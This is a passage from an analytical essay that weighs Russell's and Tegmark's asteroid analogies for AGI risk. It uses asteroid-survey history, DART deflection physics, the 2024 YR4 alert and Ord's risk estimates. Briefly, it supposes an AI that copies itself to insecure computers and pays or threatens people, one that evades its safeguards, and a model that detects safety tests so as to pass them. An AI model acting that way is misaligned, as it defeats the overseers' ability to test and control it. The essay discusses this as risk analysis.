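The argument supports a small research effort much more firmly than it supports slowing or banning AI development. In 2019 the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about what to do. Russell's chapter on the debate ends with a joke, quoted in Slate Star Codex, that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research, and differ only in which part they say first. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more AI safety research, but they split almost evenly on the pace of AI development over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

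Slowing AI down has a different drawback, because it delays whatever good AI would do. Mark Zuckerberg made this point when he said that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replied that there will be no benefits if people fail to control the risks, and he cited nuclear power as a precedent. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before Chernobyl. The precedent shows that an accident can greatly reduce an industry's later growth, but not that any particular slowdown would do more good than harm. Anyone who proposes a slowdown has to include the delayed benefits in C and run the comparison again.

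## How asteroid defence works and why early warning matters

Most of planetary defence consists of looking for unknown objects, whereas in Russell's example of an asteroid due in 2069, astronomers have already found the object and calculated its path. Astronomers calculate an orbit for each object they find and check whether it could hit the Earth in the next century or so. If engineers couldn't deflect one that was going to hit, governments could still evacuate the impact area. According to NASA, no known asteroid larger than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years.

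### Searching without a known threat

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as the Earth. Four years later the US Congress told NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, estimates that astronomers then knew of about 200 such asteroids, or some 20% of the total (Astronomy, 2025). None of the known asteroids was going to hit the Earth, so the worry was about the 800 or so that nobody had found.

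The search has removed most of that worry without anyone deflecting an asteroid, because finding one nearly always shows that it will miss Earth. NASA now counts 874 asteroids of this size and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so astronomers have found about 95%.

In 2005 Congress extended the search to smaller objects with the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. NASA missed the deadline. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said it was about 40% of some 25,000 objects (The Washington Times, 2026). The total is an estimate, so the five-point difference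 between the two recent figures means little. If the share keeps rising by about two points a year, as it did from 2014 to 2025, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

Ground-based telescopes have trouble detecting dark asteroids and can hardly detect anything close to the Sun in the sky. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives two examples of asteroids found late. Astronomers found 2019 OK, which is 60 to 130 metres across, on the day it flew past well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD, which may be as large as 200 metres, only after it had passed. The 18-metre object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody detected it beforehand.

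NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will find asteroids, including dark ones, by the heat they give off when warmed by the Sun. NASA requires it to complete two-thirds of the survey of hazardous objects over 140 metres within five years, and hopes for 90% within 12. The NASA Office of Inspector General blames funding shortages for raising the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying its planned launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) reported in May that engineers were assembling and testing the telescope for a slightly earlier launch, no earlier than September 2027. If it launches then and needs the full 12 years, NASA will meet the target set in 2005 around 2040, about 20 years late.

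Planetary defence received $296.7 million in 2024, about 1.2% of NASA's budget, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The NEO Surveyor telescope took $255.7 million of that, which left $41 million for everything else. In May 2025 the office in charge of planetary defence had one full-time civil servant. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. But the 2026 request projected that planetary defence funding would fall to $81 million in 2028, once the telescope was built, and the inspector general warned that NASA might not launch another planetary defence mission after it.

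### Why an early push can be small

An asteroid hits the Earth only if both reach the same place at the same time. The Earth moves along its orbit at about 30 km/s, so it travels its own radius in about three and a half minutes. Making the asteroid arrive that much earlier or later is roughly enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Engineers therefore want to change the asteroid's speed along its orbit, because a small change shifts its arrival time a little more with every lap.

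Suppose an asteroid moves round the Sun in a circle at speed v and takes a time T for each orbit. A small push Δv in its direction of travel makes the orbit larger by the fraction 2Δv/v. Kepler's third law says that the orbital period grows as the size of the orbit to the power 3/2, so the period grows by the fraction 3Δv/v. The asteroid therefore arrives 3TΔv/v later after each orbit, and at speed v that delay amounts to a distance of 3TΔv. Over a total time t, covering several orbits, this adds up to

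displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t.

A backward push works as well as a forward one, but makes the asteroid arrive early instead of late. To move the asteroid by one Earth radius (6,371 km) in ten years, the push must change its speed by about 0.7 cm/s. With only one year left, the change must be ten times as large, about 7 cm/s.

The geophysicist Thomas Ahrens and the planetary scientist Alan Harris used this relation in *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, a 1992 paper in *Nature*. They found that a push of the order of 1 cm/s would be enough to deflect an asteroid about a decade before impact, which agrees with the calculation above. They thought that a spacecraft could divert an asteroid about 100 metres across by hitting it, but that only nuclear explosions would be practical for much larger ones.

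The rule is an approximation, and it is least reliable when time is short. For a circular orbit it is exact only after whole orbits. A forward push at first moves the asteroid ahead of where it would have been, and the asteroid falls behind only later, so the factor of three doesn't apply to a warning of a few months. The Earth's gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. An asteroid approaching at 15 km/s will hit if its path would otherwise pass within about 1.25 Earth radii of the Earth's centre. At 5 km/s, that distance grows to about 2.5 radii. Some of the displacement may also lie along the line of approach, where it doesn't help. For these reasons a real mission could easily need two or three times the push that the rule gives. It could need far less if the asteroid were going to pass close to the Earth some years before the impact, because the Earth's gravity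 would magnify a small change made before that pass.

### The DART test

Engineers have proposed pulling an asteroid with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft, pushing it with a beam of ions, or setting off a nuclear explosion. The only method anyone has tried on a real asteroid is crashing a spacecraft into it. NASA launched the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) in November 2021, and on 26 September 2022 the roughly 580 kg spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6 km/s. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither was a threat to the Earth.

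NASA chose a pair of asteroids because astronomers could measure the result within weeks. From Earth, Dimorphos regularly passes in front of and behind Didymos, so telescopes can time its orbit from the dips in brightness. Before the impact, an orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, compared with the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. In 2023 Andrew Cheng and colleagues calculated from this that the impact had changed Dimorphos's speed along its orbit by about 2.7 mm/s.

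After the same push, an asteroid orbiting the Sun alone would take about 25 years to shift by one Earth radius. DART changed the speed at which Dimorphos and Didymos together orbit the Sun by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second, because Didymos is more than 100 times as heavy as its moon.

Part of the push on Dimorphos came from rock thrown backwards out of the crater, which drove the asteroid forwards along DART's direction of flight, much as exhaust drives a rocket. Researchers measure this effect with a number called β, the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. If the spacecraft had buried itself without throwing anything out, β would be 1. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) explains how to calculate β from the orbit. Researchers convert the change in orbital period into a change in speed, multiply it by the mass of Dimorphos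 and compare the result with DART's momentum, allowing for the direction of the debris.

Nobody knew the mass of Dimorphos, so Cheng's team assumed a density of 2,400 kg per cubic metre and obtained a β of about 3.6. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, avoided that assumption by reconstructing the debris from images and brightness measurements. They obtained a β of 2.13, give or take 0.19, and a density of about 1,435 kg per cubic metre. The gap between the two β values largely reflects the difference in density, because β is roughly proportional to the assumed mass, and scaling 3.6 down to the lower density gives 2.15. For the pair of asteroids as a whole, Song and colleagues found a β of 2.04, close to the 2.0 that other researchers had derived from the pair's motion. Their reconstruction still depends on a computer model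 of the debris. The European Space Agency's Hera probe can check the density when it begins its detailed study of the two asteroids, due in late 2026 (*Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact*, 2026).

β matters to anyone planning a deflection because it says how much push a given spacecraft will deliver, and engineers can't yet predict it well for a new target. In the solution that Song's team describes in most detail, debris faster than 1 m/s made up 4% of the mass thrown out and supplied 71% of the extra push. Another asteroid might throw out much less of this fast material. The impact also had side effects. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) estimates that the sideways momentum tilted Dimorphos's orbit by about 0.85 degrees, which Hera should be able to measure. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803)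 Didymos* (2026) reports that even Didymos, which DART didn't hit, now spins at a slightly different rate.

DART also allows a rough estimate of how much harder it is to deflect an asteroid with less warning. With a β of 2, a spacecraft like DART would change the speed of a 140-metre asteroid with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre by about 2.5 mm/s. The table shows how many such spacecraft it would take to move that asteroid by one Earth radius.

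| Time between push and impact | Change in speed needed | Spacecraft like DART |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.27 cm/s | about 1 |
| 10 years | 0.67 cm/s | about 3 |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm/s | 5 or 6 |
| 1 year | 6.7 cm/s | about 27 |

Engineers could build heavier spacecraft instead of launching 27 small ones, but a very hard push might break the asteroid into pieces that still hit the Earth. The times in the table start when the spacecraft hits the asteroid. Designing, building and flying a spacecraft takes years, and no space agency keeps one ready, so astronomers have to find the asteroid well before then.

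### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Governments decided what they would do about a dangerous asteroid before they had one to argue about. After the Chelyabinsk explosion the United Nations endorsed two groups, the International Asteroid Warning Network, which assesses threats, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies prepare a response. The groups agreed on three thresholds:

- The network issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
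- The space agencies start planning possible missions if the object is larger than 50 metres, the chance is above 1%, and the impact would come within 50 years.
- Governments should start preparing on the ground if the object is larger than 20 metres, the chance is above 10%, and the impact would come within 20 years.

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the network sent the first formal warning in its history to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's rules also required it to notify other parts of the US government. The probability peaked at 3.1% in February, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon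 in 2032*, and fell to almost nothing by the end of the month. The probability never came near the 10% threshold. Early estimates of the asteroid's size ran from 40 to 90 metres, so it may or may not have met the size threshold for planning a mission. The space agencies discussed it and chose to wait for more observations.

When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, it is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then drop sharply. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's orbit somewhere along a line. Suppose the line is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. More observations shorten the line again, usually leaving the Earth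 off it, and the chance drops to zero. So even when an estimate has risen to 3%, the next good observations will probably rule out an impact.

A collision with the Moon remained possible for another year. Its probability had reached 4.3% after the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, and astronomers didn't expect to see the asteroid again until 2028. They then found two chances to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope, on 18 and 26 February 2026. *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032* (Feller, 2026) reported that the asteroid, which is 53 to 67 metres across, will pass about 21,000 km from the Moon and poses no significant risk to the Earth over the next century.

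With slightly worse luck, 2024 YR4 would have become too faint to observe while the risk to the Earth was still 3%. Governments would then have had to choose between paying for a mission that would probably turn out to be unnecessary and waiting until 2028 to find out whether they needed one. Suppose a mission takes three years from approval to reach the asteroid. If governments approved it at the end of 2025, the spacecraft would hit the asteroid four years before the possible collision with Earth and would need to change the asteroid's speed by about 1.7 cm/s. Waiting until the end of 2028 would leave only one year between the two dates, and the required change in speed would be four times as large.

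### Whether the search is worth the money

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the United States was spending too little on asteroids. NASA's budget for finding them was then about $4 million a year. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council estimated that impacts kill an average of 91 people a year over the very long run. In almost every year nobody dies, but rare disasters kill enormous numbers. The council compared programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $250 million a year. It thought the $10 million programme could not complete the survey Congress had ordered, while the $250 million programme could also pay for a test deflection. It treated the spending as insurance and left politicians to decide how much to spend.

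At the regulators' figure of $10 million per death, the council's average of 91 deaths a year amounts to a loss of $910 million a year. By this rough estimate, spending $297 million, as NASA did in 2024, breaks even if it prevents about a third of that loss. The average must be lower now, because astronomers have found more of the large asteroids since 2010, but most of the money goes on a telescope whose discoveries will be useful for decades. The best global health charities could save about 60,000 lives with the same $297 million, so average deaths alone can't justify funding asteroid defence over them.

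Jason Matheny reached a much more favourable result in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) by counting future generations. He considered a $20 billion system that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by asteroid this century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, the system would save a year of life for every $2.50 spent. If humanity had only 1,000 years left, each year of life saved would cost $4,000. The cost rises to about $125,000 if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, with 40 years left each, although that leaves out the smaller impacts the system might also prevent.

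## How far AGI resembles an approaching asteroid

Two published versions of the asteroid comparison support different conclusions. In the 2019 version, an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in 2069, and Russell says people would set up a "worldwide emergency project" at once, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

The asteroid example shows only that a danger can be far off and still need work now. It can't show that AGI is coming, because Russell stipulates the collision, while many of his opponents dispute that AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2069 can agree with everything Russell says about the asteroid and still see no need for an emergency project on AI.

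Space agencies waited for more observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 even when it had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth. It could have devastated a city but not ended civilisation, so waiting risked much less than it would in Russell's example. But the urgency in his example comes from the certainty of the impact as well as its size.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a point that supports Russell's argument. He dates an existential catastrophe to the last moment when people could have prevented it, which may be long before anyone dies. Suppose engineers need 15 years to develop and fly a deflection mission, and the asteroid then needs 10 years to drift off course. The deadline for starting work to prevent the 2069 impact is then 2044. If AGI is coming, it has the same kind of deadline, but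 nobody knows how to calculate it.

The physicist Max Tegmark published the other version in Time in April 2023. He imagines astronomers finding a large inbound asteroid, with half of them giving it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He would expect humanity to launch a mission to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and complains that the main responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". He bases the comparison on the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip and lobbyists.

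Tegmark relies on expert opinion rather than assuming the disaster, so his comparison depends on the quality of his source, a survey AI Impacts ran in 2022. He slightly overstates its result. The median was 10% only on the question about people losing control of advanced AI, and the answers covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The latest survey comes closer to supporting his claim.

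The larger difficulty is that astronomers would probably not split this way over a well-tracked asteroid, because they would calculate the chance of impact from the same observations and get nearly the same number. If half of them put the chance at 10% or more and many others put it near zero, the sensible first step would be to find out why they disagreed. The 2022 survey question also set no date. The international thresholds for asteroids apply only to impacts within 20 or 50 years, so a planetary defence official would need to know when the asteroid was due before applying them to Tegmark's figures.

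### Searching before anyone has found a threat

The history of asteroid surveys suggests a third comparison. Congress ordered the search in 1998 without knowing of any asteroid heading for Earth, because an undiscovered one might be dangerous and looking was cheap. Similarly, a person can think that AGI might be dangerous and that planning for it is cheap without believing that it will arrive, or that half of AI researchers are right about extinction.

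This version of the comparison supports modest spending. Planetary defence has consisted mainly of a search, one test deflection and thresholds agreed in advance. The counterparts for AI are tests of what systems can do, research on alignment, and rules agreed in advance for what developers and governments will do if a test result is bad enough. The history of asteroid surveys would not justify an emergency project, or a halt to an industry, before the search had found something. Christiano and others who see a high risk within a few years think the search has already found something. They are comparing AGI to an asteroid that astronomers have found but not yet tracked well, and they need evidence about AI to justify that comparison.

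Searching also works better for asteroids than for AI. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. But when testers find an AI model harmless, they learn little about the model that replaces it a few months later, so AI monitoring will never be 95% complete.

AGI resembles a comet more closely than an asteroid. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that comets 10 km across are about as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids of that size. They are harder to detect and deflect because they fall towards the Sun from the far reaches of the solar system. He had no method to recommend for dealing with them, but thought astronomers should spend some time on "blue-sky thinking" about new ones. Early alignment research resembles such a programme, which would be cheap and speculative and would begin before anyone had detected a threatening comet.

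### Measurements, theory and remedies

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position and calculate where it will go, whereas estimates of the danger from AGI are judgements. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, explains why this matters even to people who accept putting probabilities on one-off events. Two astronomers may start with very different estimates, but observations soon bring them to the same one. People who disagree about AI may not converge, because they disagree about what the evidence means.

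Two researchers can agree on how likely a new model is to be dangerous, then disagree after it passes its safety tests. Suppose both start at 50% and expect a safe model to pass 95% of the time. The first thinks a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, so her estimate of the danger falls to 17%. The second thinks a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, because it would detect the tests and behave well, so his estimate falls only to 49%.

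In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful, but argue that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion, for example. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of how researchers estimate existential risks, is less dismissive. It recommends that researchers choose their methods more critically and make more use of structured procedures for consulting experts.

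The lack of measurements weakens the case for any expensive response to AGI, since a government could spend a great deal on a danger that isn't there, but it makes paying people to find better measurements more worthwhile. Asteroid hunters similarly had no orbits for most large asteroids until they looked.

Researchers also have no agreed theory of how AGI would behave. Engineers can use the laws of motion to calculate how far a given push will move an asteroid in ten years, but nobody can predict from a model's size and training whether it would resist correction. Scientists settled the basic facts about asteroids before governments spent much on planetary defence. According to Ord, they confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Congress gave the order 18 years later. If AI researchers waited for the same agreement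 before starting, they might not start until AGI existed.

Without a theory, nobody can predict how long the preparation will take, which was Russell's reason for starting at once. But research without a theory is more likely to go in the wrong direction, and some early work on AGI will turn out to be about machines that nobody builds.

Engineers have deflected an asteroid, but nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control. This difference is smaller for threats of extinction, which the comparison is usually about. The asteroid DART hit was only 150 metres across, and Ord was surprised to learn, while writing *The Precipice* (2020), that none of the proposed methods would work on one big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. The calculation that gave about three spacecraft like DART for a 140-metre asteroid with ten years'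 warning therefore gives about a million for a 10-kilometre one.

People also have no remedy for an asteroid of the size Tegmark has in mind. They would have to invent one, as Russell assumes when he writes of developing the means to counter the threat. The lack of a remedy strengthens the case for early research as long as researchers can make some progress toward one, since otherwise starting early achieves nothing.

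### Intentions, benefits and builders

Unlike an asteroid facing a deflection mission, an AI system might react to an attempt to control it. Ord thinks this makes it easier to see how a bad outcome could become a global one. He points out that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to control a large share of the world's military power, mostly by getting other people to do things. An AI system could in principle copy itself to millions of poorly secured computers and pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. Ord offers no evidence that this is likely, but the scenario shows why the system wouldn't need robots.

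The case for early work is stronger if AGI could look for ways around its safeguards. Engineers can test a deflection method on one asteroid and expect the same physics to apply to another, but safeguards against something that may try to evade them usually take longer to develop, as people who work on computer security know. On the other hand, alignment researchers hope to train AI to be safe, which is impossible with an asteroid, and a system with that goal could help them.

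Unlike an asteroid, AGI could also do a great deal of good. Tegmark includes "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" among the excuses he takes from the film. The joke is a little unfair to people who want the benefits of AI, and he goes on to agree that superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty if it were aligned. These benefits weaken the case for stopping or delaying AI, because people would go without them or wait longer for them. They hardly affect the case for safety research, which would help people get the benefits. They also make the danger more likely, because, as Russell notes, nobody would have a reason to develop AI if it had no potential benefits, and then there would be no risk.

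The most important difference between AGI and an asteroid is that people are building AGI and could stop. Protecting against AGI could therefore consist mainly of inspecting the organisations that build it.

In a discussion with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thought developers' reluctance to switch on a machine they knew to be dangerous was a weaker reason to skip early work than people might hope. Governments built nuclear weapons knowing how dangerous they were. He was more worried that the evidence about AI would stay ambiguous, so that some people would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who thought it was small would go ahead.

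Having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will be too optimistic about the risk and proceed. Suppose ten companies assess the risk independently, and each has only a 20% chance of judging it low enough to proceed. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real companies read the same research and watch one another, so their judgements aren't independent, but the chance still rises with the number of companies. Tegmark makes a similar point about the pause campaigners proposed in 2023, writing that "no player can pause alone".

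People could avoid the danger by stopping AGI development, which somewhat weakens the case for a technical remedy. That option also gives countries more reason to start work early on agreements and ways of checking that others keep them, because they rarely negotiate such things quickly.

Finally, many AI experts, unlike astronomers tracking an asteroid, have a financial stake in what they are assessing. They work for companies that sell AI, or depend on those companies for funding, which could lead them to understate or overstate the danger. Tegmark suspects that some understate it, and cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Ng suspected the opposite, saying in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was helping to cover up the loss of jobs. A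 company may also gain from a warning that makes its product sound powerful.

These interests weaken Tegmark's version most, because it depends on trusting the experts. They are also a good reason to pay for monitoring by people outside the companies. Any competent observatory can check an asteroid's orbit, but outsiders need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models.

### Toby Ord's odds for the two risks

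In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that an asteroid or comet has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Using a very different method, he puts the chance for unaligned AI at 1 in 10, which is 100,000 times higher.

For asteroids, Ord could start from a count. Astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and believe there are no others, because they haven't found a new one in a long time. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, they use the rate of new discoveries to estimate how many remain unfound. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century it is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the orbits of the known ones and none will hit in that time. Ord's figure in the book is higher, presumably because it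 also covers comets and smaller asteroids. It also includes his own judgement, since nobody knows how many people would survive a large impact.

His 10% figure for AI is the product of two judgements. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He took the 50% partly from surveys of AI experts and the public. The 20% reflects the views of people working on alignment, who find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful.

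Ord treats his estimate as rough. He told Wiblin and colleagues that somebody who said 2% would not be far from his view and should respond to the risk in much the same way. His estimate includes outcomes in which people survive under the control of an AI system, because they would still have lost their future. His odds also allow for some response to the dangers. He puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, but thinks it would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly ignored it.

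Toby Ord warns in the book's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thinks even this is too confident. He accepts that the evidence on asteroids is fairly good, but thinks the true risk from AI could be lower than 1 in 10 by several factors of ten. He also couldn't tell whether Ord's figure includes disasters in which AI does what a malicious owner wants. Aird is probably right about the precision, but Ord's ranking of the two risks would hold even if his figure for AI were a thousand times too high. The risk would then be 1 in 10,000, still a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets.

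Poole (2025), in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, puts asteroid strikes among the catastrophes far more likely than AI to destroy the planet, and calls estimates of AI doom pseudo-scientific. A reader who accepts Ord's asteroid figure can agree with that ranking only by putting the risk from AI well below one in a million. Even if the existing estimates for AI are unscientific, a number that low also needs evidence.

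Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reaches a low estimate more carefully. One group he compares AGI with is other things that people have said could cause human extinction, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. He reasons that the arguments about AGI are mostly intuitive, so the record of similar claims is a natural benchmark. The average estimate for this group is 0.0054%, or about 1 in 19,000. An average that gives less weight to the highest estimates is about 1 in 270,000. The choice of average matters because the earlier break-even point of 1 in 80,000 lies between the two.

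Asteroids and exploding stars are a poor guide to AGI, though. Ord argues that the natural risk of extinction must be much lower than 1% per century, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion. No such record exists for a technology that nobody has built. Biological weapons are the best comparison in the group because people make them, and Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is far higher, at 1 in 30.

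*The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord's review of how the biggest risks had changed, covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not asteroids. He evidently doesn't think AI and asteroids pose risks of similar size. The asteroid comparison is useful for thinking about when to start planning for AGI, but not for estimating how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe.

### Overpopulation on Mars and a message from aliens

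Ng's comparison with Mars was partly about whether anyone could do useful work now. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in 2015, he said that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said the same of AI turning evil, which he thought might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was therefore denying both premise 1 and premise 4 of the argument for starting early. Russell's asteroid doesn't answer his objection to premise 4, because someone can agree that a slow remedy needs an early start and still not know what work to begin with.

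Ng expected a long wait for human-level AI because translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Tegmark draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same fact. He writes that Einstein's brain did better physics than GPT-4 after learning from much less data, so better designs must exist, and an AGI set to look for them could find them quickly. The gap between human and machine learning shows that there is room for improvement, but not how long people or machines will take to find it.

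Russell objected that AI, unlike a mass move to Mars, is already under way. The Mars comparison also misleads about speed. If a settlement of 1,000 people doubled every 25 years, it would take about 500 years to reach a billion, and the settlers would see the problem coming for most of that time. Ng's advice to wait is reasonable for a danger that grows slowly and visibly. Good's idea of machines that design better machines is a reason to doubt that AI would give as much notice.

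Russell's book *Human Compatible* includes a later version of the 2014 comparison with arriving aliens, which a Time profile of him retells. The aliens email humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Russell's aliens resemble AGI more than an asteroid does. They are intelligent, they might help or harm people, and they could react to whatever people do to prepare. Their arrival date is also a range, as it is in forecasts of AGI. But Russell again assumes the arrival, this time by having the aliens announce it in an email. No such email has come, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor can cite alien invasions as something governments are right to ignore. The closest equivalent for AGI is the set of forecasts in the earlier table, which are guesses.

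The aliens, like an asteroid, come from somewhere else, so people can only prepare for them. AGI, however, is something people are trying to build. According to the profile, Russell himself spent the first half of his career helping to bring it closer. Several companies are now competing to finish it, and nobody is sure what it will be like.

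## The costs of waiting and of starting too soon

The earlier calculation of how much is lost by waiting assumed that a year of work achieves the same amount whenever people do it. Toby Ord dropped that assumption in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He asked when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good, and concluded that the answer depends on the kind of work.

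### Ord's reasons for working early and late

Ord's reason for waiting is near-sightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway. Her choice would have been reasonable, but she could have achieved more by working later, when she knew what mattered.

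Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier people do them. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices soon, so Ord recommends early work on strategy, which he calls course setting. He also recommends self-improvement, meaning gaining advantages that last and take little effort to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Someone who earns a degree at 20 can use it for much longer than someone who earns it at 50.

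Growth means using effort now to get more effort later. Money invested at 3% a year above inflation doubles in about 23 years. Recruiting can produce faster growth for a while. A group that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times as large after 25 years, which fits Ord's guess that an hour of early recruiting could yield a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and Ord warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.

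The last reason for starting early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. However many builders there are, they can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research also has to be done in order. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He has since given an example from arms control, in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. He described how the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they had scrapped nuclear bombers. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people have such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, whereas many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on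 it.

In 2014 Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that work on growth or direction would produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, an hour of recruiting or strategy in 2014 was worth about 100 hours of specialised research. He didn't derive either number from data, and he said a quantitative model might improve on his analysis.

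Ord concluded that people should build general capacity first and do most of the specialised research later. Money, influence and committed people can go to whatever turns out to matter, so their value hardly depends on foreseeing what that will be. He allowed some early research, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible or to make the subject respectable among academics, but only because it would help steer the effort or make it grow.

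His timetable depended on how long people had to prepare. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and he recommended a decade of mostly general work. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original timetable specialised research should now have a larger share. Forecasters also now expect human-level AI sooner, which strengthens the case for this shift.

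### Planning when the date is uncertain

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He thinks nobody has the evidence to justify a much narrower range, and that even people known for short timelines don't really claim to have it. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. On that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

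Politicians may take such a wide range as permission to assume whatever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Ord also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are upon us, when people will have time only for crude, hasty measures.

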